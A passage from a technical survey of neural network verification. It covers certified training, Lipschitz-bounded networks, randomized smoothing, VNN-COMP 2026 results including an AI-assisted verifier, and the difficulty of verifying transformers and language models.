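Suppose there are three classes and the margins on the unaltered image are 3 and 2, which gives an ordinary loss of 0.17. If interval bound propagation can guarantee only that the margins are at least −1 and −0.5, the verified loss is 1.68. An attack might find an image with margins of 2 and 1, for an adversarial loss of 0.41. The true worst loss within the radius is therefore between 0.41 and 1.68. Adversarial training lowers the adversarial loss, while certified training lowers the verified loss.

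Gowal and colleagues introduced training on interval bounds. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that Gowal and colleagues had to enlarge the radius gradually, over hundreds of passes through the data, to keep training stable. The resulting networks are easy to verify but inaccurate, because they must also guard against outputs that the loose bounds allow but no image in the radius can produce.

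The more recent methods therefore mix in attacks. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, uses a weighted average:

```
L = α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv,      for some α between 0 and 1
```

With α = 0.1 (unrelated to the slopes in CROWN), the loss in the example is 0.53. SABR, from 2023, gets a similar effect by computing interval bounds only over a small box around the image that the attack found. Neither loss is a true upper bound on the worst case, but training doesn't need one, because a verifier with tighter bounds and branching produces the proof afterwards.

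De Palma added an adversarially trained network as a teacher. Training penalizes the new network, the student, when its internal features differ from the teacher's on the same image. As with the loss, the penalty combines the features under attack with interval bounds on the features. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. In one run, the same verifier succeeded on 1.2% of images for the teacher and 64.4% for the student.

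The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, for some of the best results of 2026. The networks of Ladner and colleagues are MTL-IBP models used as a VNN-COMP benchmark. For Kaulen and colleagues, each entry is for the network with the highest certified accuracy they list. TinyImageNet consists of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Ladner and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues | De Palma, mean of six runs |
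|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54%, 66.04% | 79.87%, 64.54% | 81.59%, 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19%, 35.49% | 50.98%, 35.35% | 55.18%, 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21%, 27.81% | 39.75%, 30.67% | 43.86%, 27.61% |

On CIFAR-10, the competition networks lead on both clean and certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues have the highest certified accuracy and De Palma the highest clean accuracy. Small differences deserve little weight because De Palma allowed the verifier 600 seconds per image and the others allowed 1,000. Certified accuracy can also depend heavily on the verifier. A wider version of the first competition network has higher clean accuracy (85.37%) and lower certified accuracy (60.28%) than the original, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images, so the wider network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%.

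Kaulen and colleagues doubt that such single figures rank the methods fairly. Every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method depends on the trade-off each team chose. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 training trials per method on each benchmark and kept the networks that no other beat on both measures. Older methods turned out to be much better than their reputation. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, had scored 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy at 2/255 in an earlier systematic comparison. With better settings, it reached 76.33% and 60.94%.

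At a perturbation radius of 8/255, they concluded that progress had stalled. Plain interval training, the oldest method in the comparison, reached 35.35% certified accuracy with good settings, almost matching the competition network's 35.49%. Clean accuracy rose more between those two networks, from 50.98% to 57.19%.

They also found that researchers commonly use the test images to choose their settings, a practice they call "clearly problematic" but followed in their main experiments for comparability. When they instead chose settings on a separate fifth of the training images, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. If the networks never saw that fifth, some of the drop could come from training on fewer images. Even so, published certified accuracies are probably somewhat higher than the same networks would achieve on new photographs.

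### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Melis and colleagues note that all recent state-of-the-art training methods are based on interval bounds, the loosest in common use. This is surprising because one would expect tighter bounds, which are closer to the true worst case, to make better training objectives.

De Palma attributes this to the loose bounds being smoother and more continuous. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights, but CROWN's bounds can jump under a common rule that sets the slope of a ReLU's lower line to 1 if u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. For a unit with l = −1, the lower line is z itself if u is 1.01, which goes down to −1, but it is 0 if u is 0.99. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the guaranteed minimum from −1 to 0. Training follows the local slope of the loss, which does not reflect such jumps.

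On this account, tight bounds are hard to optimise but not bad in themselves. De Palma cites work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and other work that tries to make those relaxations easier to train with.

Experiments by Kaulen and colleagues also suggest that looser bounds aren't always better. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner units and a tighter linear bound for the output. At a radius of 2/255, it beat plain interval training by about five percentage points in certified accuracy, and the best settings kept a larger share of the tighter bound to the end of training. At 8/255, the best settings for certified accuracy had almost entirely dropped the tighter bound by the end. The advantage of loose bounds may be greatest at large radii. MTL-IBP beat CROWN-IBP at 2/255 using only interval bounds and attacks, so adding attacks helped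 more than tightening the bound.

Interval bounds also have the practical advantage of being more general than linear relaxations, according to *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, cited here as *Position* (2025).

### Networks whose outputs change slowly

A second approach limits how fast the outputs can change with the input, so the proof takes almost no computation. A network has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by any distance moves its list of scores by at most K times that distance. Distance here means ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

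Suppose an adversary changes the input by δ. The scores then move by at most K·‖δ‖₂. A margin is a weighted sum of the scores with weights 1 and −1. That list of weights has length √2, and the margin can therefore shrink by at most √2·K·‖δ‖₂. The answer cannot change as long as

```
‖δ‖₂  <  (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·K)
```

If K = 1 and the two highest scores are 3.0 and 2.2, the certified radius is 0.8/1.414, or about 0.57, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Computing it takes a single run of the network.

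It is hard to find a valid K that is small. The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, but this product can be far larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the values unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. Ten such pairs would give a bound of about a million, which is too large for a useful certificate.

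Designers avoid this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. If every layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, the product of the constants is also 1. Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that most of these networks had 32 million parameters or fewer.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales to two billion parameters. Each training step multiplies an orthogonal matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. Computing the rotation exactly is slow, but large networks train in small steps, so the first few terms of a series are accurate enough. Once per pass through the data, *LipNeXt* replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

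LipNeXt also had to replace convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring parts of an image. The paper proves that to preserve all distances, a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, must do no more than shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position in various directions and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing. Its nonlinear step takes the absolute value of some units, which, unlike a ReLU, preserves the overall size (norm) of the values.

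On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, LipNeXt reached 85.0% clean accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy, compared with 81.6% and 70.6% for BRONet, a strong network from 2025. A larger LipNeXt trained with extra images from a generative model reached 92.7% and 81.7%. These figures are not comparable with those for certified training because the radii allow different changes to the image. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 lets an adversary change one colour value by 36 steps of 1/255, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 steps each, while an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 allows two steps on every value.

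These networks have long been weakest on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. At a radius of 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. At a radius of 1, a second version of LipNeXt reached 41.0% and 22.4%, while LiResNet, an earlier network with 51 million parameters, reached 18.8% and 14.2%.

Size explains only part of this progress. At 36/255, the earlier BRONet certified 40.7% with 86 million parameters and generated training images. LipNeXt certified half a percentage point more with over 20 times as many parameters, but without the generated images. Hu and colleagues say that their gains do not level off with size. In their tests on 400 ImageNet classes, wider networks kept improving, but going from 64 to 128 layers changed certified accuracy from 26.9% to 26.8%. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, a network four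 times as large certified fewer images at 108/255 (43.3% instead of 45.9%). More data may therefore matter as much as more parameters.

### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing puts no conditions on the network at all. It turns any classifier f into a new one, g. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value and returns the class that f would choose most often over all such noisy copies. Nobody can compute g exactly, so the method estimates it by sampling. The standard procedure, from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), has four steps:

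1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, say 100, and take the most frequent class, A, as the candidate.
2. Run f on a fresh and much larger set, say 100,000 copies, and count the votes for A.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability of A that holds with a chosen confidence, say 99.9%.
4. If p is above ½, return A with the certified ℓ2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

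Step 2 must use new copies because counting the first votes again would overstate the support for a class that won partly by luck.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a share p of the distribution lies less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. The radius comes from the worst case when an adversary shifts the image by δ. Among all classifiers that choose A with probability p on noisy copies of the original image, the one that loses the most votes for A after the shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image, and the vote for A stays above one half until the shifted image reaches it.

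Sampling limits the radius severely. Suppose all 100,000 copies vote for A. If A's true probability is p, this happens with probability p^100,000, which is 0.001 when p is about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ. A unanimous vote of a million copies would certify only about 4.35σ. If 99% of the 100,000 copies vote for A, the radius is about 2.3σ. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the image harder to classify.

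This computation has to be repeated for every image. If the network processes 1,000 images a second, 100,000 copies take 100 seconds, and a test set of 10,000 images would take over 11 days. Hu and colleagues say that most evaluations have therefore used at most 1,000 test images. They also consider the chance of a false certificate, typically kept below 0.1%, unacceptable for security-critical uses. That seems too strict as a general rule, since many other parts of a deployed system fail more often, but the risk does matter where a certificate has to be absolute.

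The guarantee covers only g, so a developer who certifies g but deploys f, because one run is faster than a vote, has no guarantee. Deploying g requires a vote on every input, and a vote with too few copies can return the wrong class.

Smoothing nevertheless gives the strongest ImageNet results. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by first removing the noise with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually denoising them. An image certified at 0.5 is also certified at any smaller radius, so their method certified at least 71% at 36/255 (about 0.14). Four years later, LipNeXt certified 41.2% at that radius. The smoothing result, however, has only a probabilistic guarantee and relies on large pretrained models.

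Smoothing with Gaussian noise is much weaker against ℓ∞ changes. If every one of d values may change by ε, the total ℓ2 change can reach ε√d. At ε = 8/255, this is 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 12.2 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying a radius of 12.2 would take noise with a standard deviation σ of about 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

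The table compares the three approaches.

| | Certified training | Lipschitz-bounded networks | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Guarantee | Deterministic, for the network itself | Deterministic, for the network itself | With stated confidence, for the smoothed classifier |
| Cost per image | Up to 600–1,000 seconds of branch and bound | One run of the network | Often 100,000 runs |
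| Network | Any that the verifier can bound | Only special layers | Any classifier |
| Clean accuracy lost | On CIFAR-10, 6.7 points at 2/255 and 23 at 8/255, compared with adversarial training (De Palma) | On ImageNet, 16 points when the radius rises from 36/255 to 1 (Hu and colleagues) | Rises with σ |

### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

Making a network robust may reduce its accuracy, even if nobody tries to prove that it is robust. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) described an artificial task in which one feature indicates the right class 95% of the time. Many other features are each only slightly informative, but together they are almost always right. An ordinary classifier relies on these weak features and scores close to 100%. But an adversary can reverse all of them with a small change to each, so a robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to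 95%.

Researchers disagree about whether photographs resemble this task. If images of different classes always lie more than 2ε apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at radius ε, because the regions around the images never overlap between classes. Yang and colleagues (2020) measured these distances on CIFAR-10 and found them well above 2 × 8/255. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods. The separation implies that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but a network might still be unable to learn it from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

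De Palma's comparison of teachers and students shows how much accuracy networks lose when they are trained to be provable, beyond any loss from adversarial training. At 8/255, the adversarially trained teacher scored 78.16% on clean images and 41.62% under AutoAttack. The provable student, with the same architecture, scored 55.13% on clean images, 23 points lower, and 36.80% under attack. A stronger attack might lower the teacher's 41.62%, but that cannot explain the loss on clean images.

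At small radii, much of the clean accuracy lost to certified training has turned out to be avoidable. Better settings alone raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy by almost nine points at 2/255, and also raised its certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, tuning by Kaulen and colleagues raised SABR's clean accuracy from 30.58% to 42.10% and its certified accuracy from 20.96% to 27.42%. Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss is inherent.

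At 8/255 the case for a real limit is stronger, because old and new methods alike reach about 35% certified accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at this radius. He points out that Lipschitz-based networks do better on the same benchmark, and that the best of them, SortNet, uses a different architecture. If he is right, the limit comes from combining ReLU networks with these bounds, not from requiring a proof.

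## How well do the best verifiers perform today?

In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, the best verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), either proving the property or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, a newcomer written largely by an AI model, came second with 3,108. The significance of these totals depends on which instances the competition included and how many of them a much simpler program could also settle.

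### How the competition works

A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 100 photographs to check. The 2026 benchmarks also included controllers for aircraft and drones, malware detectors, database indexes and networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid. Ladner and colleagues report that 11 teams entered 13 tools. Every benchmark uses the same file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties, and the organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of three machine types of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, while the other two have fewer processors and a GPU with 16 or 24 GB of memory.

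Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits. Verifiers had 20 seconds per instance for a small text classifier and an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier. A correct answer earns 10 points regardless of speed, a timeout or "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

The organisers then scale each benchmark so that the tool with the most points gets 100, and add up the scaled scores. A tool can therefore score 100 without settling every instance. On a benchmark of networks from certified training, α,β-CROWN got 100 for settling 38 of 60 instances, and Vibecheck got 86.8 for settling 33. Scaling also gives every benchmark the same weight, whether it has 12 instances or 1,080.

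Participants vote on the benchmarks. Those with support from at least half of the participants form the regular track, and the rest form the extended track if they get at least one vote. Teams have little reason to vote for networks that their tools can't read, so the regular track probably favours problems that many tools can already attempt. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks, and the extended track had six, with 245 instances.

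The competition report is inconsistent about this division. Its overview table labels seven of the 24 regular benchmarks as "extended", and another table lists Vibecheck with 25 benchmarks in a track of 24. But the detailed results follow the 24-benchmark division, and they add up to the totals above.

### Who settled what

The table shows the regular-track results for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that finished ninth. The last column counts answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

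| Tool | Score | Settled | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

PyRAT and NeuralSAT settled similar numbers of instances, but PyRAT ranked higher because of NeuralSAT's penalties. If NeuralSAT's 94 penalised answers had scored zero, it would have finished third with about 1,866 points. The extended track had the same top three, with 600 points for α,β-CROWN, 574 for Vibecheck and 478 for PyRAT.

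α,β-CROWN settled every instance in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. One of these was ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance benchmark, where Vibecheck and PyRAT also settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. That includes property 7, on which Reluplex ran out of time in 2017.

Of α,β-CROWN's 209 failures, 200 were on image classifiers: 77 on a benchmark of small vision transformers, 40 on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), and 83 on five other sets of image classifiers. Six of the other nine were on an object detector. The tool's success rate on individual benchmarks ranged from 61.5% for the vision transformers to 100%, so its overall rate of 94% is a poor estimate of how often it would succeed on a new problem.

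### A verifier written largely by an AI model

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software whose developers describe what they want and leave most of the coding to an AI model. Vibecheck combines most of the established techniques, including bound propagation with tuned slopes, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming, with branch and bound on a GPU.

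Vibecheck settled at least as many instances as α,β-CROWN, which builds on papers going back to 2018, on 14 of the 24 regular benchmarks. It also far outperformed nnenum, an earlier verifier from the same university, first developed by Bak. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, nnenum won the first competition in 2020. An updated version finished eleventh in 2026.

The result is good evidence that a small team can now reproduce and combine the field's published methods in months. It is much weaker evidence that an AI model can invent better ones, since Wehbe and Bak describe only the branch-and-bound solver as new, and they qualify that with "maybe". They also had advantages that other users of Claude Code would lack. Bak has worked on verifiers for years, and VNN-COMP's website lists him as one of its two general chairs. This is not unusual, as organisers also worked on CORA, NeuralSAT, NNV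 and SuperSimple. Many of the benchmarks were public from earlier years, so the developers could test each change against them, which probably helped.

Vibecheck fell furthest behind on road-sign classifiers with weights limited to +1 and −1, where it found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36. That benchmark accounts for 39 of the 65 points by which Vibecheck trailed. The difference in the extended track came almost entirely from a new variant of ACAS Xu, on which Vibecheck settled 38 of 50 instances and α,β-CROWN settled all 50.

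### How far a simple tool gets

SuperSimple is a baseline that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote to measure how much of the competition is easy. It first searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent. If that fails, it tries to prove the property with CROWN and then with α-CROWN. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran on the machine without a GPU.

It still settled 46% of the instances, but over half of its 1,551 results came from one benchmark of small text classifiers. On the other 23 benchmarks, it settled 32%, compared with 91% for α,β-CROWN.

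The baseline found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, the best tool, but only 27% as many proofs. Proofs account for about nine-tenths of the difference in their total answers. A tool's total is therefore a poor measure of its ability to prove properties unless we also know how many of its answers were counterexamples.

SuperSimple's results also show that some benchmarks no longer separate good verifiers from basic ones. On the malware detectors, it settled 149 of 150 instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN and one more than Vibecheck. It proved nothing on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, partly because the proposers had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. It also ran without a GPU, which may have prevented some proofs.

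### What makes an instance hard

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The next table compares benchmarks of very different sizes, and its last two columns show how many instances each tool settled.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
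| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Malware detectors | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

PyRAT proved none of the properties of the smallest network in the table, but 15 of 18 properties of the largest. The drone properties cover regions of possible states, while a robustness property covers only inputs close to one image.

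Input dimension matters mainly because it limits input splitting. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, but 2^3072 for a CIFAR photograph. This is why a network with two inputs can be easy to verify even if it has millions of parameters. Networks with many inputs can also be easy to verify if the bounds computed before any splitting are tight enough, as with the malware detectors.

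Unstable units have a more direct effect. Relusplitter, a benchmark by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, isolates that effect by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable units. Suppose the input z of a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3, so the unit simply outputs z. One could replace it with

```
2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)
```

which also equals z, but now both ReLUs are unstable. Neither the function nor the property has changed, and yet the verifier has more to approximate or split. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 instances in this benchmark, which included some of the original networks, while PyRAT settled 94 and Bright, a newer branch-and-bound tool, settled 82.

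A larger perturbation radius makes proofs harder but attacks easier. The slowest instances tend to be those where neither succeeds easily. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks from certified training, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 6.58% of the images for the standard-width CIFAR-10 network trained for radius 2/255, but on only 1.34% for the one trained for 8/255. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the radius, because each network was trained for its own radius, and training for a larger one usually puts more weight on tight bounds.

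The same experiment included a wider version of each network, which allows a fairer test of size. Widening raised the share of timeouts from 6.58% to 14.33% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 2.36% to 4.01% on TinyImageNet, but left it at about 1.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. So larger networks are harder to verify than otherwise similar smaller ones, though not always. Altogether, verification timed out on 2,994 images, using almost 35 days of computing without reaching an answer.

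Training method probably matters more than any of this for image classifiers. De Palma's comparison of teacher and student showed that one network can have almost no provable images while another with the same architecture has well over half. But certified training doesn't make every image easy. Kaulen built the competition's certified-training benchmark from 60 images across the whole range of running times. α,β-CROWN had settled 42 of them with up to 1,000 seconds each and timed out on the other 18. In the competition, with an average limit of 360 seconds, it settled 38.

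The type of layer can also make verification fail. The road-sign classifiers use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, and no tool proved any of their 45 properties. Linear bounds fit such a jump badly, and gradient attacks also work poorly because the function is flat everywhere else.

### What 138 million parameters means

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters and the largest network in the competition. It is therefore fair to say that verification scales to networks of that size. But the properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and the single-pixel ones are far easier to prove than you would expect from the network's size.

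VGG-16's first layer applies 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels, at every position in a 224 × 224 image, which makes about 3.2 million units. Changing one pixel can affect only the units at the nine positions around it, or 576 units. The rest keep exactly the values they had for the original photograph. Later layers spread the change more widely, but at most three of the input numbers vary, so splitting the inputs is also practical.

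A verifier also has less to bound than the parameter count suggests. About 103 million of the 138 million parameters are weights feeding a single layer of 4,096 units, so they take up memory but add only 4,096 ReLUs.

Even the properties that let every input value change can be easy to prove if the radius is small enough, because few units are then unstable. Ladner and colleagues give no radii for this benchmark. The 18 proofs therefore show that verifiers can load a network of this size and compute useful bounds for it, but not that they can prove VGG-16 robust at a radius like 2/255, which researchers commonly use for much smaller networks.

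### From 2024 to 2026

Comparing total scores across years would be misleading because the highest possible score rose from 1,600 in 2025, with 16 regular benchmarks, to 2,400 in 2026, with 24. The instances, time limits and best tool on each benchmark can also change, so even scaled scores on a benchmark with the same name may not be comparable.

Participation in VNN-COMP has grown since 2024. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) covers eight teams and 20 benchmarks across two tracks. Eight teams also entered in 2025, but one withdrew, leaving seven tools on 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

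α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. NeuralSAT came second in 2024, according to George Mason University's *George Mason’s ROARS lab retains its ranking as a leader* (2025), and again in 2025, before dropping to fourth. The reports for 2025 and 2026 list exactly the same version of its code. If that is right and not just a line copied from one report to the next, NeuralSAT didn't get worse. Vibecheck arrived, and PyRAT, which had moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU, overtook it with the help of NeuralSAT's penalties. The 2026 rules for checking counterexamples were also stricter.

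The properties that verifiers check have become more varied. Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format, new in 2026, can express nonlinear conditions and properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. Before that, people who proposed benchmarks often had to build such conditions into the network. Four of the extended benchmarks, with 50 instances each, were available only in the new format. α,β-CROWN settled all 200 of these instances, Vibecheck 187 and PyRAT 139. Only 80 of α,β-CROWN's answers were proofs, and the other 120 were counterexamples.

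### Using more than one GPU

No machine in the competition has more than one GPU, so its results don't show how much extra hardware would help. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested α,β-CROWN's software on two GPUs, mainly to get around memory limits.

They tried two ways of dividing the work. The first splits both the weights and the matrices built by bound propagation as it moves backward through the network. For one very wide layer, this cut peak memory from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two. In deeper networks, though, the results were much looser because this method relies on interval bounds. The second method, described earlier, splits only the stored weights and leaves the bounds unchanged.

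A rough estimate shows why the second method saves less. Take a network with d layers of equal width, and let C be the number of bound matrices in memory at once, each as large as one layer's weights. With P GPUs, the peak memory on each, in units of one layer's weights, is about:

```
one GPU:     d + C
P GPUs:      d/P + 1 + C
```

The extra 1 represents the layer whose full weights the GPU needs at that moment. With d = 4 and C = 2, two GPUs reduce the peak from 6 to 5, and adding more could not bring it below 3. The measured savings of 34–39% were larger than this estimate. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference to overheads that the formula omits. They have not tested more than two GPUs.

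The savings from dividing the weights between two GPUs disappeared during branch and bound. For one network with six layers of 256 units, the weights took up about 1.5 MB and the tuned slopes about 1.5 GB, so dividing the weights did not reduce peak memory, which was 1,537 MB on a single GPU and 1,541 MB on each of two. A larger CIFAR-100 network gave a similar result, with 4,611 MB on one GPU and 4,642 MB on each of two.

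Early runs seemed to show a 27-fold advantage for two GPUs over one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced it to a difference in settings that gave the single GPU a different workload, and the advantage vanished once both setups processed the same cases. The second GPU doesn't speed up the search either, because both GPUs run the same branch and bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose giving each GPU a different part of the input set to speed up the search, and dividing the slopes instead of the weights to save memory.

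## Can transformers and language models be formally verified?

Verifiers can prove properties of transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, but so far they have mostly done so for tiny ones. VNN-COMP 2026 tested verifiers on two transformer image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, has about a million times as many.

The competition's transformers are also simplified. Ladner and colleagues describe two models, one with two layers and one with three, that both use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. The models correctly classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, respectively. The property to be verified is local robustness at a radius of 1/255, half the smaller of the two usual radii. The designers removed nearly all images on which an attack succeeded, as well as those for which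 a CROWN-like method could easily prove robustness. Of the 200 images left, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 in 100 seconds each, and most of those are probably robust.

### Why attention loosens the bounds

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), or an image into patches, and represents each one as a vector. Its attention layers pass information between them. From each token's vector, a layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v by multiplying with fixed weights. It then computes

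```
score_ij   =  q_i · k_j / √d
weight_ij  =  exp(score_ij) / Σ_m exp(score_im)
output_i   =  Σ_j weight_ij · v_j
```

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The second line is the softmax function. It makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so each output is a weighted average of the values.

In the ReLU networks described earlier, a verifier multiplies uncertain quantities only by fixed weights. Attention multiplies two uncertain quantities together, first a query by a key and then an attention weight by a value. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, the query is q = 1 + x, and the key is k = 1 − x. Both q and k lie between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic bounds their product by 4. But q is large only when k is small, so the actual product, 1 − x², never exceeds 1.

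Linear bounds recover part of the difference. Neither factor exceeds 2, so the product is at most 2q and at most 2k, and therefore at most their average, q + k. The x terms cancel in this sum, which leaves a bound of 2. Splitting at x = 0 gives the exact bound of 1. Where x ≥ 0, q is at least 1 and k is at most 1, so (q − 1)(k − 1) ≤ 0, which rearranges to q·k ≤ q + k − 1 = 1. The same argument works for x ≤ 0, with q and k swapped. In a real transformer, though, each score adds up many such products, which depend on hundreds of inputs, so a verifier can't split them all.

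Softmax causes a similar loss. Suppose a token attends to two others whose scores both lie between −1 and 1, so each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both values are 10, the output must be 10, because the weights sum to 1. A verifier that bounds the two weights separately allows anything from 2.4 to 17.6. If it also bounds the numerator and denominator of each weight separately, it allows a weight of 3.7.

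Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation. Both depend on the input, and if the bounds allow a standard deviation close to zero, the bound on the quotient becomes very large. Batch normalisation uses fixed numbers once training is over, so a verifier can treat it as an ordinary linear step. That is probably why the competition's designers replaced layer normalisation with it.

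As in other networks, these losses compound with depth. Longer inputs add to the problem. The competition's networks split a photograph into four or 16 patches, whereas a text might contain 1,000 tokens, which can require up to a million scores for each set of queries and keys in each layer.

A proof can still succeed if the perturbation is small enough. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build attention classifiers that they can prove robust by hand, as test problems with known answers. They show that a perturbation of size ε changes the gap between a token's highest attention score and any other by at most εC, where C depends on the weights and the size of the token vectors. If every gap is larger than that, each token keeps attending most to the same token. They also bound how far the attention output can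 move, and require the classifier's margin to exceed the largest drop in that margin this could cause. A trained language model is not guaranteed to have such gaps or margins.

### Robustness to changes in the words

A word can't be changed by a small step the way a colour value can, so researchers either replace words with others from a list or move a word's embedding, the vector that represents it, by a small distance. Both methods give a set of vectors that a zonotope can enclose. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) extended zonotopes to perturbations measured in norms other than ℓ∞. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes to certify the fairness of language models, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses them, through the verifier CORA, to verify parts of language models.

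A zonotope around several word embeddings also contains vectors that represent no word, so a proof can fail because of an input that nobody could type.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 12-layer language model from 2019. The method tries to prove that the most likely next token stays the same under every small change to the embeddings. For changes within a radius of 0.002, it certified this property for 20 of 50 text samples.

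These certificates are weaker than the proofs described so far because they rely partly on an estimate. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 possible next tokens, and bounding them all in detail would take too much computation. The method bounds some in detail and covers the rest with an estimate multiplied by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 gave a certification rate of 54% but apparently produced some false certificates. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no false certificates on the 50 samples at three radii. By the 3/n rule, false certificates could still occur on up to about 6% of texts.

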